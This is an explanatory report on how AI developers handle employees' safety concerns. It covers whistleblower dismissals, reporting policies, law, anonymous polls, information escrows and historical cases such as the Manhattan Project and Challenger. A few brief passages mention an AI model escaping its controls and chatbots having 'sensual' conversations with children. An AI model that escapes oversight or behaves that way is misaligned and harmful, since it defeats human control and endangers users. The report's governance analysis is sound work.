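Staff probably learned more from OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 than from the search tool. The company suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of leaking model architectures to an outside safety researcher. According to Mint, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, found that some had used disappearing messages with that person, and summoned them a week later to be fired. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns.

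Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company fired him over how he communicated with METR but didn't tell him what he had said wrong. He also said that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni denied leaking anything. The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that their former colleagues were now afraid.

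The researchers have an interest in describing the dismissals this way, and OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish. But even if OpenAI is right about the leak, staff who do not know what they may share will tend to share much less than the rules allow. The researchers had also been warning managers that new architectures could make AI systems harder to understand or control. It is difficult to explain that concern without describing the design, which is secret.

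### The Manhattan Project

The US government's wartime program to build the atomic bomb left much better records of how secrecy affects dissent. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, limited what each worker knew so strictly that many did not realize they were helping to make a bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out that this also left few people who could object to using the bomb.

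Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their work by 1944 and began discussing what the bomb would mean. The Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how they got around the order by booking a small room with a large anteroom, where everyone "waiting" could talk. John Simpson, a young physicist there, later recalled not knowing that senior colleagues, including James Franck and Leo Szilard, were deeply engaged with the same questions. He hadn't known because of the security rules, not because he or his colleagues were too timid to speak.

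In July 1945, Szilard wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan. The first version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, got 59 signatures in Chicago. To win more support, he rewrote it to oppose atomic attacks unless Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed this version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17.

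Szilard also sent copies of the first version to the project's sites at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he argued that secrecy increased the scientists' responsibility because the public did not know there was a choice to make. He told colleagues that they risked only the displeasure of those in charge. That same day, Groves wrote to Britain for information about Szilard's reliability (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*).

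At Oak Ridge, military authorities halted the petition because it implied that a usable bomb existed. The security concern was legitimate, but they did not offer the scientists a safer way to register their views. Howard Gest, a chemist who signed there, later searched the archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* (Gest), he counts 67 Oak Ridge signatures on a version that called for demonstrating the bomb before using it, and says he found no evidence that Szilard ever knew about them. At Los Alamos, laboratory director J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate the petition.

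Szilard handed the Chicago petition to his superiors on July 19. It passed through Groves and reached the office of the Secretary of War on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials filed it and never sent it to Truman. After the war, the Army reclassified it as secret. According to Szilard, an officer guessed that this was because Groves did not want readers to conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government declassified the petition in 1958.

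### The Chicago poll

That July, Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago project, asked for a poll of its scientists. Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, had section chiefs show staff five options, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) records 150 votes from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
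|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most militarily effective way | 23 | 15% |
| Hold a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Hold an experimental demonstration in the US for Japanese representatives, then offer the same chance | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

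People have added up these votes to support opposite conclusions. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, combined the first two rows and wrote that 61% favored using the bomb in a military setting. Others combined the second and third rows and found that 72% wanted a demonstration first. Ptak (2008) combines the first three rows and notes that 87% accepted some military use.

The disagreement is mostly about what the 69 people who chose a "military demonstration" meant, because nobody asked them. They may have imagined a bomb dropped on a naval base or an almost empty area, but Compton had used the same phrase in June for an attack on a city, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Still, 85% chose something other than the most effective military use, so Nichols was wrong to tell Groves that the scientists' papers and the poll generally supported the existing plans.

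The poll let people express doubts anonymously, but they learned little from it about each other's views. Daniels had the question sheets returned and destroyed, and the results were not published until 1948.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not keep out spies, although officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 believed it had (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). The secrecy may still have limited how much each spy could learn. Staff of AI developers have more freedom than Szilard's colleagues did, since they can resign and read about their employer in the press, but they too may depend on managers to learn what is happening in other projects.

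### Letting concerns meet without spreading secrets

The five employees in the earlier example need one reviewer who can see all five projects, not access to each other's work. They also need permission to tell that reviewer about small oddities before any of them is sure there is a problem. The reviewer could then check how many similar tests found nothing wrong. If a company cleared five reviewers and each had the same 0.1% yearly chance of leaking, they would add only about half a percentage point to the yearly risk of a leak, though any leak could be worse because they would know so much.

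OpenAI already has a body that might do this. In 2025 the company told Obsolete that it had brought safety governance together under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff. But the policy OpenAI published at the time did not name the members, and an employee with a minor worry is more likely to approach someone they can identify.

Outside reviewers depend less on the company's managers but may see less. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, though not to model architectures. OpenAI has tried embedding reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Neither arrangement would fully cover a concern like Korbak's about a new architecture. For that, a developer could clear one or two outside reviewers to see the design and let them publish only whether they shared the concern.

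Companies could also write down what staff may say without clearance. An employee might be free to tell any colleague, "I have an unresolved safety concern about this model," without giving the evidence. A competitor would learn little from a monthly count of such concerns, but staff could see whether others had concerns too. Similar rules for conversations with METR would make it easier to judge whether someone like Korbak had said more than the company allowed.

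Leaders can still use reviewers as an excuse for not listening to staff. In 1945, four senior scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised the government on using the atomic bomb. They reported that their colleagues disagreed about its use, without saying how many held each view, and they themselves supported immediate military use. Officials later cited this panel as proof that the scientists had been heard, and as a reason not to send Truman the petition.

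## Which internal practices bring concerns out

A reporting channel brings a concern to someone who can act on it, but it does not show employees that their colleagues share the concern. Suppose that 12 engineers at an AI developer each use an anonymous hotline to report that managers skipped the same safety test. The compliance team then knows of 12 reports, but each engineer knows only of their own. Even a good channel can therefore fail to break a spiral of silence. Anonymous polls, recorded dissent and a few other practices show staff what their colleagues think, but AI developers have published much more about their reporting channels than about these practices.

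### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. In a policy that October, OpenAI (2024) promised to investigate reports of lawbreaking or broken company rules. It referred concerns about strategy, research plans or launches to the teams responsible for them, so an employee who thought a launch was reckless would have taken that concern to the team planning it.

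In January 2026, OpenAI replaced this with a 13-page policy that treats "AI safety concerns" as a separate category (OpenAI, 2026). This category includes any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The compliance team reviews these concerns with experts and can pass them to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board.

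Compliance checks whether the right people made a decision with enough information, rather than whether they decided well. OpenAI says this check is "not considered a formal investigation". Only intentional violations of safety policy, or breaches of the law, count as misconduct and go to investigators. Suppose an employee reports that a new model helped a tester plan a cyberattack, and the executives who approved its release had already seen that result. Compliance could close the report without anyone reconsidering the release.

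| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic's scaling policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes |
| Who handles a safety concern | The team responsible for the subject | Compliance, with experts | The officer in charge of the policy, or another executive |
| Deadlines | None | For misconduct only: 2 business days to acknowledge, 30 days to update | None, but a promise to investigate promptly |
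| Feedback to the reporter | At OpenAI's discretion | Notice that the review has ended | None promised |
| Appeal | None | None | None |
| Published statistics | None | None | None, but quarterly updates to the board |

In 2024, OpenAI forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously. It did not repeat that ban in its 2026 policy, but said it had no access to the metadata that would reveal a reporter's identity. The 2026 policy also lists unauthorized use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct. Staff who set up a private group to compare concerns might therefore break the policy while following its advice to speak up early.

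In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the earlier version, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so they may not have caused the changes. AIWI counts the new deadlines among the main improvements, although they appear only in the part on misconduct. It found no right of appeal and no separate procedure for reports about senior leaders, and could not tell how independent the compliance team was.

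Anthropic published its own whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Reports go through NAVEX, an outside vendor's system, to the executive in charge of the framework. Reports about that executive originally went to Anthropic's president. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, they must go to at least one board member.

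The issues staff can report through this channel depend on what Anthropic has promised. The company now sets out safety recommendations for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own, so an employee who thinks a model falls short of them may have no breach to report.

Anthropic also runs an emergency alert system and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. If everyone at the company can read the forum, employees can learn what worries their colleagues. Anthropic does not specify in its public description who has access.

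### What other developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, asked companies about their policies in late 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said they accepted anonymous reports and that their investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval.

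Their other answers differed more. Google DeepMind claimed the shortest deadlines, with an acknowledgment within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. xAI had no deadlines, and its policy explicitly covered only violations of the law, so it would not cover a concern about a dangerous but lawful release.

The companies were describing their own systems, some of them generously. OpenAI chose the option for full protection of disclosures to outsiders, including journalists, but explained in a note that its policy specifically protected reports to government agencies. Google DeepMind said it had a public whistleblower policy and pointed to Google's code of conduct, which the Future of Life Institute did not accept as such a policy. In its review of company disclosures, the institute also noted that Meta's code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy that the public cannot access.

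None of these companies publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. Other industries are more open, and AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI's campaign for such openness has met some resistance. Transformer reports that one AI company, which AIWI declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

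Such figures would give a reporting channel some of the benefit of a poll, because staff could see how many others had reported concerns. A count of zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody was worried or that nobody trusted the hotline.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to employees who report concerns, and inform officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy did not explicitly commit to the monthly or quarterly updates, though the company may provide them in practice. The law also requires the state's attorney general to publish anonymized totals of employee reports each year, starting in 2027.

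SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. A product engineer who happens to find a dangerous result may not qualify, although a more general California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. The danger must also be specific and substantial and arise from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A general fear that companies are moving too fast would probably not count.

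Even an employee with legal protection has to show that they were punished because of their report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. The paper argues that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 makes this somewhat easier, because once an employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

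The EU's Whistleblowing Directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. In some circumstances it also protects them if they go public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the directive only covers reports of broken EU law, so it too offers little to someone worried about a lawful decision.

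Federal protection in the United States is patchier. AIWI notes that the Supreme Court has denied the protections of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, to people who report only inside their company. Enforcement has also weakened. The SEC awarded whistleblowers $60 million in its 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise.

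The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the company broke no law.

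Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act would replace state safety laws for the most advanced AI, including California's, with federal rules. Whether the whistleblower protections survived would depend on the final wording.

### The trade-secret objection

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets. Executives fear that staff could leak secrets and call it whistleblowing, according to the publication Transformer. The worry is reasonable, since an employee who warns about a secret design may have to describe it.

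Lawmakers can address much of the concern about exposing trade secrets by limiting who receives them. Since 2016, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report suspected lawbreaking. Congress could extend the same immunity to reports of serious danger. Officials might still leak the secret, but a report would not automatically reveal it to competitors. Anthropic's support for SB 53, which contains whistleblower protections, suggests that the company objects to broad protections rather than to all of them.

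The objection has less force against practices that reveal only totals, such as the share of staff who want more testing.

### Whether channels work

The best evidence on hotlines comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), a study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the ones they did face cost them less. In an article on an earlier version of the study, the researchers said that companies with one standard deviation more reports had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

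This finding is useful for managers who see a busy hotline as a sign of trouble. But Stubben and Welch did not assign hotlines or reports to companies at random, and a well-run company might both encourage staff to report problems and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. All the companies were customers of one hotline provider, so the study compares heavier with lighter hotline use, not companies with and without a hotline.

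Most hotline reports concern familiar problems such as harassment, theft or improper accounting, which investigators know how to check. A concern that a future model will evade human control is harder to confirm, and a single missed warning could lead to disaster. Lawsuits and fines are a poor measure of AI risk because the company may not have broken any law before the harm occurs.

AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Among those that had lost money to misconduct, a third said they uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. EQS sells whistleblowing software, so it has an interest in this result, and the 80% figure leaves out any damage the companies never discovered.

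Using a channel can also be dangerous for the person reporting. AIWI reports that 95% of retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers start there, which partly explains the figure. About 75% of the people behind successful SEC cases had reported internally first. If that share applied to all whistleblowers, the other 25% would account for only 5% of the retaliation, and internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer it. But the two percentages describe different groups, and a company can hardly punish someone for a confidential outside report it doesn't know about. The figures are therefore better evidence for anonymity than against internal channels.

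Staff will also give up on a channel if nothing comes of their reports, as Jones and Kelly warned about healthcare. Debevoise advises companies to explain to whistleblowers, where appropriate, what the alternatives would cost and why they may not be feasible. An explanation might persuade an employee that the company's decision was sound. It would at least show that someone had read the report, which matters to people who stay quiet because they expect to be ignored.

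A company could make its hotline more useful with little effort by telling each reporter how many others had raised the same concern. In the opening example, each of the 12 engineers would then learn of the other 11. To protect people's identities, the company could give a range, such as "more than ten", and give no number when only a few people had reported the concern.

### Polls and protected answers

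When a company polls its staff anonymously and publishes the results, everyone learns at once what their colleagues think, including colleagues who never reported anything. Large companies already do something similar on other subjects. Google, for example, has surveyed its staff about pay and leadership and shared company-wide results with them. No AI developer is known to share survey results about safety concerns with its staff.

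If staff do not trust their employer to keep a poll anonymous, one remedy is to add random errors to the answers, so that no recorded answer proves what a person said.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested this method in a phone survey about mistreatment by managers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. For some workers, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, and the interviewers explained this beforehand. A worker who complained could then plausibly claim that the computer had recorded the complaint at random.

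Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% of workers to about 6%, reports of sexual harassment from 1.8% to nearly 7%, and reports of threatening behavior from about 10% to 14%. Neither spending time building rapport with workers nor leaving team names out of the records significantly increased reporting. Workers evidently needed protection that did not depend on trusting the interviewer.

The pollster can still recover the true total. Suppose that 30 of 100 staff at an AI developer have a safety concern and everyone answers honestly, but the system changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20%. On average, it records 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 44 concerns. If *r* is the recorded share and *g* the probability of changing a "no", the true share is

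(r − g) / (1 − g)

which here is (0.44 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 30%. The estimate is less precise than an ordinary count, especially for small teams. It also gives investigators no details to follow up, so a company would still need a channel.

The Bangladesh trial is strong evidence that fear of being identified keeps workers quiet and that a technical guarantee can reduce that fear. But the trial concerned mistreatment that workers had experienced themselves, and someone with a safety concern may also be unsure whether there is a danger.

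### Recorded dissent

A committee deciding whether to release a model could collect its members' written opinions before they meet, then read out the totals. In the earlier example of an Abilene paradox, all seven members wanted a delay but voted for release. Hearing "seven for delay" would end the misunderstanding. A unanimous total would also reveal how each person had answered, but nobody would have much reason to mind. If six members wanted a delay and a powerful chief executive did not, the chief executive would learn how much doubt there was, but the totals would not settle who had the final say.

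The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants, lets staff attach a written objection to a document before managers approve it. An employee who disagrees with an established position can also file a differing professional opinion. A panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision then reviews the opinion, and one member comes from a list of names the employee suggests. A senior manager gives a written decision, which the employee can appeal. The agency publishes a summary and can release the full file if the employee agrees.

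Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument, including on appeal. But the file became public in 2014, and his colleagues and outside experts could read his reasons and the agency's reply.

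Such a procedure addresses employees' belief that speaking up is futile better than their fear of doing so, because the agency has to answer the objection but generally knows who made it. Employees who expect their careers to suffer may not use it. An AI developer would also be reluctant to publish a file about an unreleased model, though it could show the file to staff with access to the project.

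Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. It collects internal feedback on its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify them. The feedback goes to the chief executive before approval, and afterward to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members. This makes it harder for executives to hide objections from directors. But Anthropic does not promise to show the feedback to other staff or answer each objection, so an employee with doubts may not learn who shares them.

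The company promises to share the unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. This addresses missing information more than misjudgment. In the earlier example, where five people had each seen one warning sign, someone who read a complete report might see all five signs.

### Incident reports that colleagues can read

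In December 1974, the crew of a TWA flight approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it through their company's new internal system, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crew.

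The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers and others send reports of dangerous incidents to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines and so cannot punish the people who report. NASA analysts can call the reporter for details, then remove anything that would identify the person. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA puts reports in a public database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter.

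Aviation incident reporting lets pilots report problems and learn what their colleagues have reported. A pilot who nearly misread an instruction can discover that others made the same mistake, which suggests that the instruction was confusing rather than that the pilot was careless. Staff at AI developers could submit short accounts of odd test results to an outside body, which would remove secrets and circulate the accounts to cleared staff at several companies. A shared collection might have helped the five employees, none of whom was worried enough to use a hotline.

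The comparison with pilots is weaker for disputes about company strategy. Pilots mostly report specific events, often their own mistakes, and receive some immunity in return. An AI researcher who thinks executives are taking too much risk is criticizing people with more power, and has no mistake of their own to report.

### Information escrows

An information escrow holds a confidential report and releases it only once a set number of matching reports exist. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed such systems for people who would make an allegation if they knew they were not the only one. The nonprofit Callisto built one that lets survivors of sexual assault find out whether someone else has named the same perpetrator.

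Suppose a team at an AI developer has 40 staff, of whom 24 share a safety concern. Each of the 24 will sign a public letter only if at least ten others have signed. The letter starts with no names, so everyone waits and it stays empty, even though all 24 would sign together. Nine employees who signed regardless of the count would not change this, but ten would, because the next person would then see ten names.

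With an escrow, each person deposits a sealed signature. The signatures become public only if at least 11 people deposit one, because each signer wants ten others to sign too. Depositing feels safe because the signatures stay sealed if too few people take part. On the closing date, the operator counts 24 signatures and releases them all. The escrow removes the need for someone to go first, so people can sign without becoming braver or changing their minds about the danger.

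| Staff who deposit a signature | Names released by an open letter | Names released by an escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 24 | 0 | 24 |

The result depends on how many people use the escrow. If each of the 24 independently had a 50% chance of depositing a signature, the chance of reaching 11 would be about 73%. If each had a one-in-three chance, it would fall to 14%. Staff who greatly underestimate how many colleagues agree may see no point in depositing a signature, so the misjudgment that keeps them silent in public could also weaken the escrow. A poll showing broad concern would help bring in more signatures.

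Matching people's concerns is also difficult. If eight of the 24 write about skipped tests, eight about weak security and eight about the pace of development, no group reaches 11. The operator could offer a few fixed statements to sign, but broader wording that attracts more people is also less informative.

A dishonest manager could also use the escrow as a trap by depositing ten false signatures and waiting for a real employee to add the eleventh. The operator must therefore check that each signature comes from a different employee, without telling the employer who signed. An outside organization would be a more credible operator than the company's own compliance team. Cryptographers have designed escrows that split the information among several operators, so that no single operator can read a report early.

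Escrows suit concerns that can wait. An employee who discovers that a model is about to escape its controls should tell someone immediately, and an escrow could do harm if it gave people a reason to hold back such a warning. No AI developer is known to run an escrow.

### Trials of correcting mistaken beliefs

These practices assume that people act differently once they know what others think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this among about 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Most privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men did.

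The researchers randomly chose half of the men and told them the true figure for their group. They then offered all the men a choice between a gift card and a job-matching service for their wives. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, the wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

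The 9-point rise is close to the 10-point difference that the average link between perceived support and speaking out would imply. But the men chose privately, and the information was about something they could do themselves. The effect on speaking up could well be smaller at an AI developer, where an employee who criticizes a release must do it in front of managers and cannot stop the release.

Research on student drinking is less encouraging. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) found that Princeton students who discussed how they misjudged each other's attitudes reported drinking less several months later than students who discussed responsible drinking. However, a 2015 Cochrane review by Foxcroft and colleagues, which combined 70 trials, concluded that telling students about their peers' drinking had effects too small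 to be of practical use.

Students may ignore a statistic if they do not believe it or do not care what the average student thinks. Drinking is also partly a habit, while signing a letter takes a single decision. Nobody appears to have run a randomized trial of whether staff are more likely to speak up when told how many colleagues share a safety concern. An AI developer with several offices could run one by publishing poll results in half of them a month before the others.

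### Matching practices to causes

| Practice | AI developers known to use it | Explanation of silence it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting channel | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI | Fear of punishment |
| Detailed risk reports for staff | Anthropic | Missing information |
| Safety poll with results shown to staff | None | Misjudging colleagues |
| Recorded dissent | Anthropic, in part | Misjudging colleagues, if staff can read it |
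| Shared collection of incident reports | None | Missing information |
| Information escrow | None | Misjudging colleagues and fear of punishment |

AI developers have concentrated on employees' fear of speaking up, which surveys and interviews with their staff suggest is a real problem. If employees also stay silent because they misjudge what their colleagues think, more hotlines will do little to correct that. The practices that would correct it are not especially expensive, but executives would find it harder to proceed with a release once everyone knew that most staff opposed it.

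None of the six does much to address employees' financial reasons for staying silent. A law that lets dismissed employees recover their jobs and lost pay reduces the risk of speaking up, but it does not protect the value of their shares. An anonymous channel does more to protect that value because it keeps the warning private.

If staff sincerely agree with the company, they are not withholding concerns. A poll would still be worthwhile, because executives who claim their employees' support could then show it. The poll would have to ask about particular decisions, and staff would need enough information to judge them.

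## Whether insiders can give early warning of a catastrophe

Getting staff to speak up prevents a disaster only if someone acts on what they say. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does. But a warning from them has to get through six steps:

1. Someone sees a sign of the danger.
2. They recognize what it means.
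3. They speak.
4. The warning reaches a person with the power to act.
5. That person believes it enough to act.
6. There is still time.

If a warning has an 80% chance of passing each of the six steps, given that it passed the earlier ones, its chance of passing all six is 26%. Legal protection against retaliation mainly helps people speak up. It does little for someone who cannot tell whether an ambiguous threat is real or whose manager isn't listening.

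### Why the cause of silence matters

Suppose 20 people at an AI developer recognize a danger and each has a 5% chance of speaking up. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Now suppose all 20 are waiting for the same cue, such as an objection from a respected senior scientist, and there is a 5% chance that it comes. The chance that anyone speaks up is then 5%, and it would still be 5% if 2,000 people knew.

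On average, one person speaks in either case, so asking employees how often they speak up would not show which case the company was in. But if the other five steps each have an 80% chance of success, the warning gets through 21% of the time in the first case and less than 2% of the time in the second. Even if someone always spoke, it would get through only 33% of the time.

Some causes of silence, such as a firing that the whole company hears about, a coming stock market listing or a meeting in which nobody objects, can keep 20 people quiet at once. Others, such as savings, family and temperament, differ from person to person, so they leave more chance that somebody speaks. If 20 employees all wait for the same cue before speaking, and the cue has a 5% chance of coming, the chance of a warning is also 5%. Adding one outside reviewer who ignores the cue and speaks half the time would raise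 it to about 52%. But if the cue does come, all 20 employees speak, and managers would find them harder to ignore than one person.

### Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had warned his managers in a memo that the seals could kill people. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a conference call not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

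NASA managers on the call objected. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch, and when NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke up. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' original advice. The managers who had heard and rejected the warning did not pass it on to them.

*Deafening silence?* warned that staff who expect to be ignored may stop speaking up. During the shuttle Columbia's flight in January 2003, engineers asked for images of a wing that foam had hit during launch, and managers declined. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it because he did not want to go around his superiors. The damaged shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. Investigators thought a rescue would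 have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early in the flight.

Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX planes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing did not tell the regulator about the test result, although some of the Boeing employees authorized to act on the regulator's behalf knew about it. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

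Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the company to stop production in the summer of 2018, but he was worried about rushed and exhausted workers, not the flight-control software involved in the two later 737 MAX crashes. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix, the plane could crash about 15 more times over the fleet's lifetime. It misjudged how soon the next crash would come and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash happened less than five months after the first.

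Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. If ten of a project's 1,000 engineers each write a serious warning about a different part, a failure in any of those parts will seem to have been predicted. Investigators seldom check how many similar warnings were wrong, or how many led someone to fix a problem before it killed anyone.

### What AI insiders have disclosed

AIWI chose its 22 published cases from more than 70 because they concern AI safety or the leading developers. The whistleblower is known by name in six of them.

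| Whistleblower | Company | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Risks of large language models | Changes to internal policy |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Algorithms that amplified harmful content | Influence on EU and UK laws |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Unsafe driver-assistance software | A recall of 2 million vehicles |
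| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexual images from an AI tool | Updated safety features |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn signers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Suppression of information about AI risks | Influence on California's SB 53 |

AIWI reports that every named case affected the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how directly Kokotajlo's case influenced the law. Haugen could have helped shape the EU's Digital Services Act but could not have prompted it, because the European Commission proposed it in 2020, the year before her documents became public. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to comment on its accounts but did not contact the companies.

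The other 16 cases come from 30 anonymous disclosures to journalists that AIWI tracked over 12 months. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists seven at OpenAI, six at xAI, two at Meta and one at Anthropic, although AIWI's summary attributes only six to OpenAI and five to xAI. In one xAI case, the sources were US government employees, not company insiders, and they described how officials used the company's chatbot.

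Few of the 16 disclosures were early warnings of a catastrophe. One was about slow progress on building data centers, and another about legal demands that OpenAI had sent to nonprofits. The closest came in April 2025, when eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Testers said that in an earlier six-month evaluation, some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. AIWI lists congressional scrutiny and a wider debate among the results, but no return to longer tests.

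Some disclosures were followed by clearer changes. After an employee revealed that a Meta policy allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, the company revised the policy. French police raided xAI's offices days after an article in which former staff described the company's weak safeguards against sexual images, though the police had probably already been planning the raid. In both cases the company's products were already in use, so the insiders may have helped limit harm but could not prevent all of it.

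### Aschenbrenner's security memo

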